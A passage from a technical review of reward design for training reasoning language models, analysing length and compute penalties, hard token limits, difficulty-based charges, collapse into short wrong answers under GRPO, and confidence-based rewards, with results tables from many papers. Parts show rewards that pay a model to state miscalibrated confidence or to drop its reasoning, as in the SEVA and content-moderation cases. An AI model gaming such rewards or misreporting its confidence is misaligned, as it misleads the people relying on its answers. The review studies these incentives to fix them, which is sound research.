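To compute F, the program subtracts the mean length of the correct answers to the same question from the answer's length and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average length has F = 0.5, so at μ = 0.2 it earns 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. A wrong answer earns 0. If the standard deviation is about 100 tokens for an easy question and about 3,000 for a hard one, 100 extra tokens on the easy question lower the reward as much as 3,000 on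 the hard one.

As long as μ is below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Arora and Zanette use this to prove that accuracy is preserved, meaning that the policy with the highest expected reward answers every question correctly, just as the best policy would with no charge for compute. The proof assumes that the model can give any probabilities to a finite list of possible responses to each prompt, and that every list contains at least one correct response, which they call coverage. A policy that gives any probability to a wrong response can't be the best one, because a wrong response earns 0 and moving its probability to a correct response would raise the expected reward.

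The two assumptions together mean that the model can answer every prompt correctly. This isn't true in the two-question example, where the model can only choose between an 80% and a 95% chance of being right on the easier question. Under the correct-only charge it chooses the guess, which lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%. If the assumptions held, the model could write the correct answer without any reasoning, and accuracy would not conflict with compute.

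The same proof works if the charge μF applies to every answer, because correct answers would still earn at least 1 − μ and wrong ones at most 0. The proposition is therefore not a reason to prefer charging only correct answers. Arora and Zanette describe the setting as highly simplified.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 3,200 mathematics problems with several values of the compute penalty μ, and tested it on GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH500 (harder ones) and AIME 2024. Accuracy fell more at higher penalties.

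| μ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

Between μ = 0 and μ = 0.4, accuracy falls by 11.3 points on the easiest set, 9.4 on the middle one and 2.4 on the hardest. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model loses 16.9, 12.3 and 3.4 points respectively. This fits the two-question example, since a correct-only charge discourages thinking most where the model is usually right. Arora and Zanette explain the drop at 0.4 differently, saying that the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. The AIME figures are also noisy, because 2.4 points is only about 7 answers out of 300.

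They calculate advantages without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because dividing cancels μ in groups where every answer is correct. When they tried dividing, the answers rapidly got shorter and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Hard limits

A hard limit of L tokens gives

R = C if K ≤ L, and 0 otherwise.

A wrong answer receives a reward of 0, and so does a correct one that exceeds the compute limit. Compute used below the limit doesn't reduce the reward. In the two-question example, if full-length thinking fits within the limit, it has an expected reward of 0.25 on the hard question and 0.95 on the easier one, so the model thinks on both. If it doesn't fit, full-length thinking receives no reward, and the model guesses on both questions unless it can learn to reason more briefly.

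In DLER, a training method from NVIDIA, the limit is 4,000 tokens. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. At the start of training, all 16 earned 0 on nearly half of the problems, mainly because they were too long. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work with hard limits lost accuracy because of the training algorithm, and they make three changes to it:

- They scale advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own.
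- They relax the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The old cap often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning.
- They discard problems on which all 16 answers earn the same reward, and sample others in their place.

Without the third change, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though using fewer than 4,000 earned no extra reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a growing share of easy problems in each batch, since the model could solve these briefly. With the change, answers first got shorter, then grew again to use more of the allowance.

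The limit can also vary by question. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method from the carmaker Li Auto, sets it at the median length of the correct answers in each group. Harder questions therefore get a higher limit, and the limits tighten as the model becomes more concise. A correct answer shorter than the median earns between 0.8 and 1, and any other answer earns 0, even if it is correct. This can remove the reward for success on questions that the model rarely solves. If only one answer in a group is correct, its length is the median, so it earns 0 and the model doesn't learn from it. *LEASH* takes a softer approach, raising the compute penalty during training whenever answers exceed a target length.

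### Charges that depend on difficulty

Several methods try to save tokens on easy questions without discouraging long reasoning on hard ones. The simplest uses length itself as a sign of difficulty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, call theirs the Powered Length Penalty, although it takes the form of a bonus:

R = C(1 + a/K^γ)

Here K is the number of tokens, and a and γ are constants. With a = 4 and γ = 0.5, shortening a correct answer from 400 to 200 tokens raises its reward from 1.20 to 1.28. Shortening one from 10,000 to 5,000 tokens saves 25 times as many tokens but raises the reward only from 1.04 to 1.06. Wrong answers earn 0. Ling and colleagues criticise relative charges like Arora and Zanette's for keeping the same pressure to shorten long answers to hard questions.

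Difficulty can also be measured directly, by how often the model solves the question during training. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced, multiplies the charge by that share:

R = C − μK · max(s, 1/G)

G is the number of answers in the group and s is the share that are correct. Because of the 1/G minimum, there is a small charge even on a question the model never solves. The charge per token is the same for wrong and correct answers to the same question. If every attempt in the two-question example used full-length thinking, s would be about 0.25 on the hard question and 0.95 on the easier one. The charges would then be 0.075 and 0.285, and the expected rewards for thinking would be 0.175 and 0.665. These match the figures under the correct-only charge, so ALP leads to the same choices even though it also charges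 for wrong answers.

How much the factor s matters depends on the training algorithm. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO and set μ to one ten-millionth per token, so using 10,000 tokens on a question the model always solves would lower the reward by only 0.001. A penalty this small has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers. When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards almost entirely cancels both s and μ, so the pressure to be brief would be about as strong on questions the model never solves as on those it always solves. If their code kept this division, scaling the penalty by difficulty probably contributed little to the savings.

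Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, avoid this problem by subtracting the group's mean without dividing. Their reward is

R = C(1 + gF)

F is again a relative length between 0 and 1, this time compared with all the answers in the group. The factor g depends on the share s of answers that are correct. It is zero when s is between 0.25 and 0.75, falls steadily to −0.2 as s rises to 1, and rises steadily towards 0.2 as s falls to 0. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer of average length earns 0.925. If only 1 of 16 is correct, it earns 1.075 at average length and more if it is longer, so the reward encourages the model to use more compute on hard questions. Wrong answers earn 0. When Wu and colleagues gave the length bonus to wrong answers too, the model wrote much longer answers but was no more accurate on AIME 2025.

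Wu and colleagues start with a per-token penalty on every answer, so the model should stop once the next token would add less to the expected reward for accuracy than the penalty subtracts. They then reduce the penalty for hard questions, assuming that extra tokens raise the chance of success at least as much there as on easy ones. But longer reasoning doesn't help with some hard questions. And a uniform penalty already directs tokens to the questions where they help most, so reducing it for hard questions makes sense only if the developer values correct answers to them more highly or wants the model to practise on them.

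### Token savings and accuracy

These methods have cut token use substantially, usually with little change in accuracy. The table compares each trained model with its starting model, except in the CODA rows, where the baseline is an otherwise similar training run without the length term.

| Source | Model | Benchmark | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Mean of five maths sets | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
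| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Mean of the same five | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Mean of five mixed sets | 23,065 → 12,447 | 82.8% → 82.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Mean of the same five | 13,880 → 11,187 | 88.2% → 88.1% |
| Ling and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | GSM8K | 1,629 → 218 | 92.6% → 90.1% |
| Ling and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 12,816 → 9,056 | 54.7% → 55.7% |
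| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mean of eight mixed sets | 3,546 → 2,982 | 65.5% → 65.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 825 → 311 | 92.5% → 92.5% |

Averages can hide losses on hard problems. The Nemotron model's mean accuracy did not change, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered that loss by scaling down the largest quarter of the parameter changes and adding only those to the original model. This raised the average length to 3,237 tokens.

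Xiang and colleagues report that training DeepScaleR-1.5B with ALP cut its token use by about 50% on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME without a significant drop in performance. These tests limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which also cut off the original model's longer answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about problems that need longer answers. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on its hardest 30% of problems as on its easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's charge, which has no term for difficulty. The two models had different starting points and training data, but the gap is small enough to raise doubts about how much the difficulty term adds.

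The measured gains also depend on the baseline, because reinforcement learning without any compute charge can itself shorten answers and improve accuracy. In Arora and Zanette's runs, it reduced DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers on MATH500 from 4,044 to 3,340 tokens and raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.3% to 85.8%. Some of DLER's gains over the starting model may therefore not come from the limit. CODA's average saving of 16% is smaller than DLER's 69%, but it is measured against a model already trained with reinforcement learning without a compute charge.

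Wu and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen3 with Arora and Zanette's charge, keeping the other settings the same. At every size, accuracy on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was 1.3 to 4.2 points lower than without the charge, while accuracy on GSM8K changed by at most 0.4 points. In Arora and Zanette's own runs, accuracy fell most on easy problems. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues started from base models, which had to learn long reasoning while the charge discouraged it.

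Liu and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the form of the charge. When they replaced the hard limit with three other length penalties and kept the rest of their method, each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none was better on both. They tested only one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Hard limits did worse when Zheng and colleagues reproduced ThinkPrune, an earlier method that tightens a limit in stages. It lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 10.0 points on a 35-billion-parameter model. It also cut tokens by 64% and 72% on the two models, compared with 46% and 42% for their own method, so part of the accuracy loss may come from how short the answers became.

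All these results come from research experiments on open models, but developers of larger systems have also used length penalties. The 2025 technical report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a length penalty in the model's reinforcement learning (cited in Arora and Zanette).

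## How compute charges produce short wrong answers

A compute charge should stop shortening a model's answers once further cuts would reduce the reward for accuracy by more than they reduce the charge. In some training runs, the answers keep getting shorter past that point, and the model gives brief, often wrong answers to problems it could solve before training.

The first cuts to a model's reasoning usually do little harm. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, interrupted DeepSeek-R1-7B partway through its reasoning on MATH500 problems and told it to answer at once. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first 75% of its reasoning, about three quarters with the first half, and nearly half with the first quarter.

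### A controlled comparison

Lee and colleagues, in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with 11 different rewards, keeping the other settings the same. Each run used GRPO with groups of 16 answers and lasted 1,200 steps. In their main comparison, a correct answer earns up to 0.3 extra for being short, and the runs differ only in a length term for wrong answers:

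R = C + 0.3C(1 − K/L) − βW(1 − K/L)

K is the number of reasoning tokens, L is the limit of 8,192 tokens, and β is the weight on the length of wrong answers. The β = 0 setting had two runs with different random seeds, and each other value had one run. The starting model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens. The table shows accuracy and average tokens during training.

| β | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
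|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 88.6%, 4,678 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 87.8%, 2,778 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with β above zero collapsed, and so did one of the two with β = 0. In each collapse, accuracy held until the answers were about half their original length, then fell by more than 20 points. The final scores are roughly what a small model gets when it barely reasons. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 with 4,582 tokens, and 69.2% with 908 tokens when it skipped its reasoning phase.

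The run that didn't collapse, which Lee and colleagues call stable, kept most of its accuracy on MATH-500 but not on harder problems. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, close to the 30–33% that three collapsed runs scored. It solved 3 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, compared with 9 for the starting model.

### Training against its own reward

The constants in this experiment don't support the explanation that the model gives short wrong answers because the reward favors guessing over longer reasoning. With β = 0, a correct answer of 5,553 tokens earns about 1.10, so the starting model's average reward at 88.8% accuracy is about 0.97. After the collapse, a correct answer earns about 1.28, but only 59.6% of answers are correct, so the average is about 0.76. The run that didn't collapse ended at about 1.03.

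These estimates are rough because they use MATH-500 instead of the training problems, count all tokens as reasoning, and assume that correct answers have average length. But the gap is large enough to suggest that training lowered the reward it was supposed to raise. This is possible because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can give a tiny difference in length as much influence as a difference in correctness.

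### The proposed mechanism

Lee and colleagues propose two ways this could cause a collapse. In the first, they assume that a wrong answer's reward is −βK, so longer wrong answers score lower.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about 0.46 when 70% of answers are correct. A longer wrong answer therefore gets only a slightly lower advantage than a shorter wrong one. But this difference always favours shorter reasoning, so its effect accumulates over many updates.

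In an all-wrong group, the division cancels β just as it cancels a coefficient on compute, so even a β of 0.01 can have a large effect on the update. Lee and colleagues argue that advantages grow without limit as the answers become similar in length, and that occasional groups like this cause sudden, large jumps towards very short answers. Shorter reasoning would also make all-wrong groups more common, which would reinforce the shift towards short answers.

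The second way can occur without a charge on wrong answers. In a group where every answer is correct, the bonus for brevity is the only difference in reward, and the division again gives it full weight. If correct answers shorten quickly early in a run, the pressure can make them shorter than the model needs. Lee and colleagues use this to explain the collapse at β = 0.

They also report that training did not collapse when the penalty used a simple length threshold. Once all answers are on the same side of the threshold, making one slightly shorter does not increase its reward.

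### Problems with the explanation

A normalised advantage can't grow without limit. In a group of 16, its magnitude is at most √15, or about 3.87. For two wrong answers of different lengths, Lee and colleagues derive a magnitude of exactly 1. To argue that the advantage diverges, they hold the difference in length fixed while the standard deviation shrinks to zero, but with two answers the standard deviation is always half the difference.

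Sensitivity to small differences in length grows. Two wrong answers of 3,000 and 3,005 tokens get the same advantages, +1 and −1, as two of 3,000 and 3,500. The model is therefore still pushed just as hard towards shorter answers when there are almost no tokens left to save.

The small constant in the denominator limits even this sensitivity. At β = 0.01, a difference of five tokens changes the reward by only 0.000006, so a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the two advantages from 1 to about 0.03. For a difference of 500 tokens, they would still be about 0.75. A tiny β could therefore plausibly influence training while wrong answers vary widely in length, but much less once their lengths are similar.

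All-wrong groups are also uncommon except on problems that the model rarely solves. With 16 answers per group, they make up 2.8% of groups when the success probability p is 0.2, and almost none when p is 0.7. All-correct groups were probably much more common in these runs, given the starting model's score on MATH-500. At p = 0.95, 44% of groups are all correct. The bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers was the same in all five runs, so the second mechanism may have supplied most of the pressure in each.

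If so, easy problems could teach the model to write less, and the habit could spread to harder problems. Once the model answers a hard problem wrongly every time, the correctness reward gives no signal to restore the longer reasoning. The experiments did not test this account directly, but it fits Arora and Zanette's finding that a compute charge applied only to correct answers caused a sharp loss of accuracy when they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation.

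#### The sign of the length term

The printed reward formula conflicts with the proposed mechanism because it penalises short wrong answers most. A wrong answer with almost no reasoning loses nearly β, while one that fills the token limit loses nothing. The formula appears in this form in the general definition and in two tables of formulas, but the analysis and its proof assume a penalty on long wrong answers.

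If the training code followed the printed formula, the β term pushed wrong answers to be longer and could not have caused the collapse in the way Lee and colleagues describe. If the code followed the analysis, the printed formulas are wrong. The results fit the printed version slightly better. Among the four runs that collapsed, answers at step 400 were longer in runs with higher β, and the run with β = 0.10 was the last to lose accuracy. But the surviving run, with β = 0, had the longest answers. With so few runs, the order could also be due to chance.

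Three other rewards in the comparison come from earlier papers, and all three collapsed on MATH-500.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Result at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO+LP | 1 − 0.3K/L | −0.3K/L | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| GRPO-LEAD | e^(−K/L) | −1 | 55.8%, 1,005 tokens |
| ReCut | 1/total tokens | −1/total tokens | 65.6%, 943 tokens |

Only the first of these gives short wrong answers a higher reward than long ones. GRPO-LEAD, as printed, gives all wrong answers the same reward, and ReCut penalises the shortest ones most. All three rewards are higher for shorter *correct* answers, which again points to the second mechanism.

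#### How much the seeds can show

All three runs with β above zero collapsed, compared with one of the two runs at β = 0. If β made no difference, and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the one survivor would be a β = 0 run 40% of the time. So this comparison is weak evidence that the length term on wrong answers matters.

In a broader count by Lee and colleagues, collapse occurred in 8 of 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 cases with a correct-only or threshold design. Taken at face value, a split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. But the 14 cases don't match the 11 configurations in the study, and the count depends on treating rewards such as GRPO-LEAD as penalizing wrong answers for length.

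The closest comparison for whether to charge every answer or only correct ones is between GRPO+LP and β = 0, which charge correct answers at the same rate per token. The single GRPO+LP run collapsed, as did one of the two β = 0 runs. The GRPO+LP run ended worse than the β = 0 run that did not collapse, and solved no AIME 2025 problems. More seeds would help, but each run took about 48 GPU-hours, and Lee and colleagues say they used so few because of the expense.

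### Paying for short wrong answers can also fail to shorten them

Han and colleagues found a different problem when they gave a length bonus to wrong answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for 100 steps on groups of 12 answers. The model wrote three answers in each group in full, and the researchers made the other nine by cutting those three at different points and having the model answer immediately. In their normal method, only correct answers receive the length bonus, which ranges from 0.05 for the longest to 1.19 for the shortest.

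Correctness earns 0.9. If wrong answers receive the same brevity bonus as correct ones, the shortest wrong answer can earn 1.19 and the longest correct one only 0.95, excluding a small reward for format. The outputs stayed long, even though one would expect this scoring to favour short wrong answers.

| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4,765 | 58.9% |
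| Length bonus for correct answers only | 2,710 | 63.3% |
| Length bonus for all answers | 4,658 | 60.2% |
| No length bonus | 3,974 | 62.4% |

Han and colleagues argue that the length bonus on wrong answers creates conflicting signals. A short wrong answer and a long correct one can earn similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. This could explain why the outputs shortened so little, but not why they were longer than with no length bonus.

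Other settings in the same experiment were just as puzzling. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on the length bonus from 1.0 to 1.5, and the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 1.0, the average length rose from 2,710 to 4,482 tokens. They suggest this happened because the correctness reward still dominated the update. If each setting had only one run, chance differences between runs could also explain much of the variation. Training may also have been too short to show a collapse, since none of the five runs in the main comparison above had collapsed by step 200.

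Both studies recommend withholding length rewards from wrong answers, but they observed opposite failures. Answers became far too short in one study and hardly shortened in the other.

### Restraining the charge on correct answers

Lee and colleagues designed the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER) to prevent both of their proposed kinds of collapse. It has three parts:

- Wrong answers get no length term.
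- The program compares each correct answer's length with a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers and never below 512 tokens.
- The weight on length starts at 0.02. After a warm-up of 200 steps, it rises by 2% per update while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by at least 2 points over a 100-step window. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

Only the third part reduces the pressure when accuracy falls. If accuracy holds, a weight that changes at every step can climb from 0.02 to its maximum in about 163 steps.

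The moving budget may sustain the pressure to shorten answers, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues intend. With the linear bonus in their main comparison, each token saved under a fixed limit always earns the same amount, so cutting 10% from a short answer earns less than cutting 10% from a long one. This contradicts their argument that a fixed limit gives increasingly large bonuses for small savings as answers get shorter. When the budget shrinks along with the answers, a 10% cut keeps earning the same bonus.

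The printed formula for the bonus, log(1 + 5(1 − K/B))/log 6, is also undefined once an answer's length K reaches 1.2 times the budget B. Above the 512-token minimum, this excludes every correct answer more than 2% longer than the recent average. The code must handle these answers in some other way, which Lee and colleagues don't describe, and the choice could matter a great deal because it affects so many answers.

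The results are good. The table compares ACOER at step 1,200 with the starting model and with step 1,000 of a run whose reward had no length term.

| Benchmark | Starting model | No length term | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 4,091 tokens | 88.4%, 2,134 tokens |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 tokens | 77.6%, 6,277 tokens | 78.1%, 3,509 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 tokens | 56.2%, 7,982 tokens | 55.3%, 5,177 tokens |
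| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens | 33.3%, 11,836 tokens | 36.7%, 8,922 tokens |

Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500. The gain on AIME is only two problems, and Lee and colleagues say that ACOER's accuracy gains over stable baselines are not statistically significant. ACOER's main benefit is that it saves tokens.

It's much less clear that ACOER prevents collapse. Its results come from a single run, and the simpler correct-only reward also avoided a full collapse in one of its two runs. ACOER did keep far more accuracy on hard problems than the correct-only reward did in that run, but the comparison doesn't show which of ACOER's three parts was responsible.

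Lee and colleagues also identify a possible warning sign. In runs that later collapsed, the share of groups whose answers all earned the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. In stable runs it stayed below 35%.

### Correct answers judged against wrong ones

Two other studies blame the way GRPO compares correct answers with wrong ones. Under a correct-only charge, if a share s of the group is correct and those correct answers have an average length of M, a correct answer's advantage before any division is

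A = (1 − s) − μ(K − sM)

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, point out that this formula compares the answer's length with sM instead of M, which they call a diluted length baseline. For example, suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, their average length is 4,000 tokens, and μ is 0.05 per thousand tokens. The formula compares the length of an average 4,000-token correct answer with 1,000 tokens, so the answer's advantage is 0.60, down from 0.75 without the length charge.

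The dilution lowers the advantage of every correct answer in the group by the same amount, so it weakens the incentive to be correct but adds no pressure to be shorter than the other correct answers. When the correct answers have similar lengths, GRPO largely removes this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because rewards of 0.8 and 0 then produce the same normalised advantages as 1 and 0. The problem should be more serious in algorithms that don't divide this way.

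Peng and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares a correct answer's length only with other correct answers, and multiplies the length part by s, as the Adaptive Length Penalty does. They tested it on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, against an ordinary linear length penalty and against reinforcement learning with no length charge. The results on GSM8K were:

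| Training | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 86.9%, 1,700 tokens |
| No length charge | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 87.2%, 1,424 tokens |
| Linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 77.2%, 224 tokens |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 86.9%, 672 tokens |

Across four mathematics benchmarks, models trained with DDCA used 19% and 26% fewer tokens than those trained with no length penalty, and average accuracy changed by less than half a point. Some of DDCA's advantage over the linear penalty comes from shortening answers less, since its GSM8K answers were about three times as long as those under the linear penalty.

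Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones, but in their results the linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest of the four benchmarks. A charge applied only to correct answers would be expected to have this effect, because it discourages thinking most where the model is usually right.

*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on correct answers that training makes less likely because their advantage is negative. In the formula above, this happens when K is greater than sM + (1 − s)/μ. With the same μ and M, a correct answer gets a negative advantage above 6,000 tokens if seven of eight answers are correct, and above 16,000 tokens if only two are.

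When the compute charge is moderate, negative advantages mostly affect long answers to questions that the model usually gets right, and the charge is meant to make those answers less likely. Hu and colleagues argue that negative advantages suppress the exploratory reasoning that hard problems need. They do more harm if the model also learns to write less on harder problems, or if μ is high enough that the charge affects those problems directly.

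SmartThinker sets the weight of the compute penalty for each group to the highest value that leaves no correct answer with a negative advantage. This weight is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so there is no pressure to shorten answers when the whole group is correct. The method also estimates the length at which answers to the question are most often correct, and penalizes only correct answers that exceed it. That estimate is likely to be noisy with groups of eight.

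On three mathematics benchmarks, SmartThinker raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B from 60.7% to 61.9% and cut its average length from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens. A version with a constant penalty on length scored 57.5% with 3,644 tokens. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative advantages, because the constant-penalty version's outputs were also 30% shorter. A smaller constant penalty might have given a similar balance of length and accuracy.

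### Shortening without a compute charge

Answers can become very short even when the reward doesn't depend directly on length. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks a policy. When the reward depended on whether the final label was right, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. It eventually gave a brief or almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False".

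The reward gave no credit for the explanation. If the model can choose the right label just as often without writing out its reasoning, such a reward does nothing to preserve that reasoning.

The shortening also made the measured rate of factual errors misleading. The rate fell during training, but mainly because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. According to Liu and colleagues at Meta, the model's reasoning was no better grounded in the policy or the content.

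They added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a target length range, then another for its quality, which a second language model scored against a list of criteria. The table shows F1, which combines the share of violations the model finds with the share of its flags that are right.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plus target length | 0.54 | 0.49 |
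| Plus quality of reasoning | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Rewarding length alone did not help Qwen3-8B, so the short explanations may not have held back its accuracy. The uncertainty is also large. The interval around Qwen3-8B's first score is 0.41 to 0.58, and the interval around its last is 0.51 to 0.71.

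## Penalising errors by stated confidence

A model can change its stated confidence as easily as the length of its answer, so if the reward depends on that confidence, training pushes the model to state whatever value scores best. That value may differ from p, the true probability that the answer is correct. Some confidence terms even give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than an honest attempt. This section ignores the compute penalty and assumes that the program marks every response right or wrong, with "I don't know" marked wrong.

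### Linear penalties and bonuses

If the reward only deducts b·q from wrong answers, where b is a constant and q is the stated confidence, the best report is always zero. An obvious repair is to add a bonus of a·q for correct answers. The confidence term then has an expected value of

a·q·p − b·q·(1 − p) = q[(a + b)p − b]

For a given question the bracket is constant, so the expected reward is linear in q. If p is above b/(a + b), the reward rises with q and the best report is 1; if p is below, the best report is 0. The term works like a bet at fixed odds with q as the stake, where a gambler who cares only about average winnings stakes everything if the bet is favourable and nothing if it is unfavourable.

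*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model lists the matching passages, reasons in steps, gives a label ("Attributable" or "Not Attributable"), states a confidence q and diagnoses any error. Most of the reward depends on the quality of these parts. The confidence term adds 0.15q if the label is right and subtracts 0.10q if it is wrong. If the label has probability p of being right, the model therefore maximises its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0 when p is below 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and 1 when p is above it.

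| p | Expected value of the honest report, q = p | Best report | Expected value of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.096 | 1 | 0.113 |

Since there are only two labels, the more likely one has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. That is above 0.4, so a model that picks the more likely label does best by always stating full confidence.

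The constants also conflict with the reason given for them. Yuan and colleagues argue that in safety-critical use a confident error does more harm than a confident correct answer does good, but their penalty is smaller than their bonus. Swapping the two constants would move the switch to 0.6, so the model would do best by stating a confidence of 0 for labels with p between 0.5 and 0.6, and 1 for labels with a higher p.

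Training did not push every stated confidence to 1, since an example output from the trained model has a confidence of 0.85. The incentive to state 1 is small, because moving from 0.85 to 1 at p = 0.85 adds only 0.017 to a reward that can exceed 1, and training lasted about 350 steps. The main evaluation metrics are accuracy, F1 and the quality of the structured output, none of which measures whether the confidence matches the share of correct labels.

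### When confidence is the sampling probability

A linear penalty does work if the model cannot choose q separately from its answer. Suppose q is the probability with which the model gives that answer when sampled, and the reward is C − q. Let q_y be the probability of answer y, and let C_y be 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected policy-gradient update is

Σ q_y (C_y − q_y) ∇log q_y = Σ (C_y − q_y) ∇q_y = −½ ∇ Σ (C_y − q_y)²

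The sums run over all possible answers, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The first step uses the identity q∇log q = ∇q. The last expression is half the gradient of the negative Brier score, summed over all answers. The linear penalty becomes quadratic because q is both the size of the penalty and how often the model incurs it.

Suppose that on one kind of question answer A is right 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and that nothing in the question shows which is right. If the reward is for correctness alone, the model does best by always answering A. If the reward is C − q, correctness minus the model's probability of giving that answer, A earns 0.8 − q_A on average and B earns 0.2 − q_B. Both are zero when the model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, so training settles there and the sampling probabilities are calibrated. However, a single sampled answer is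 then right only 68% of the time. Taking the most frequent answer from many samples still yields A, which brings accuracy back to 80%.

The result holds only if the training code treats q as a fixed number when it computes the update. If the code also differentiates the reward with respect to q, the model in the example settles at 65%. For a model that reasons before it answers, q is the total probability of all chains of reasoning that end in the same answer, so the code has to estimate q, for instance from the other answers in the group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also break the exact match with the Brier score.

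### The quadratic remedy

When the model states q as a number, the usual remedy is to subtract the Brier score, (q − C)², from the reward. The expected deduction is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = p. As q increases, the expected reward changes at a rate of 2(p − q). This incentive shrinks as q approaches p, whereas the incentive from the linear term stays constant until q reaches 0 or 1.

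Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), add the Brier term to the ordinary reward for correctness:

R = C − (q − C)²

Under reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. The expected reward is provably highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states that answer's true chance of being correct.

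### How much a correct answer must earn

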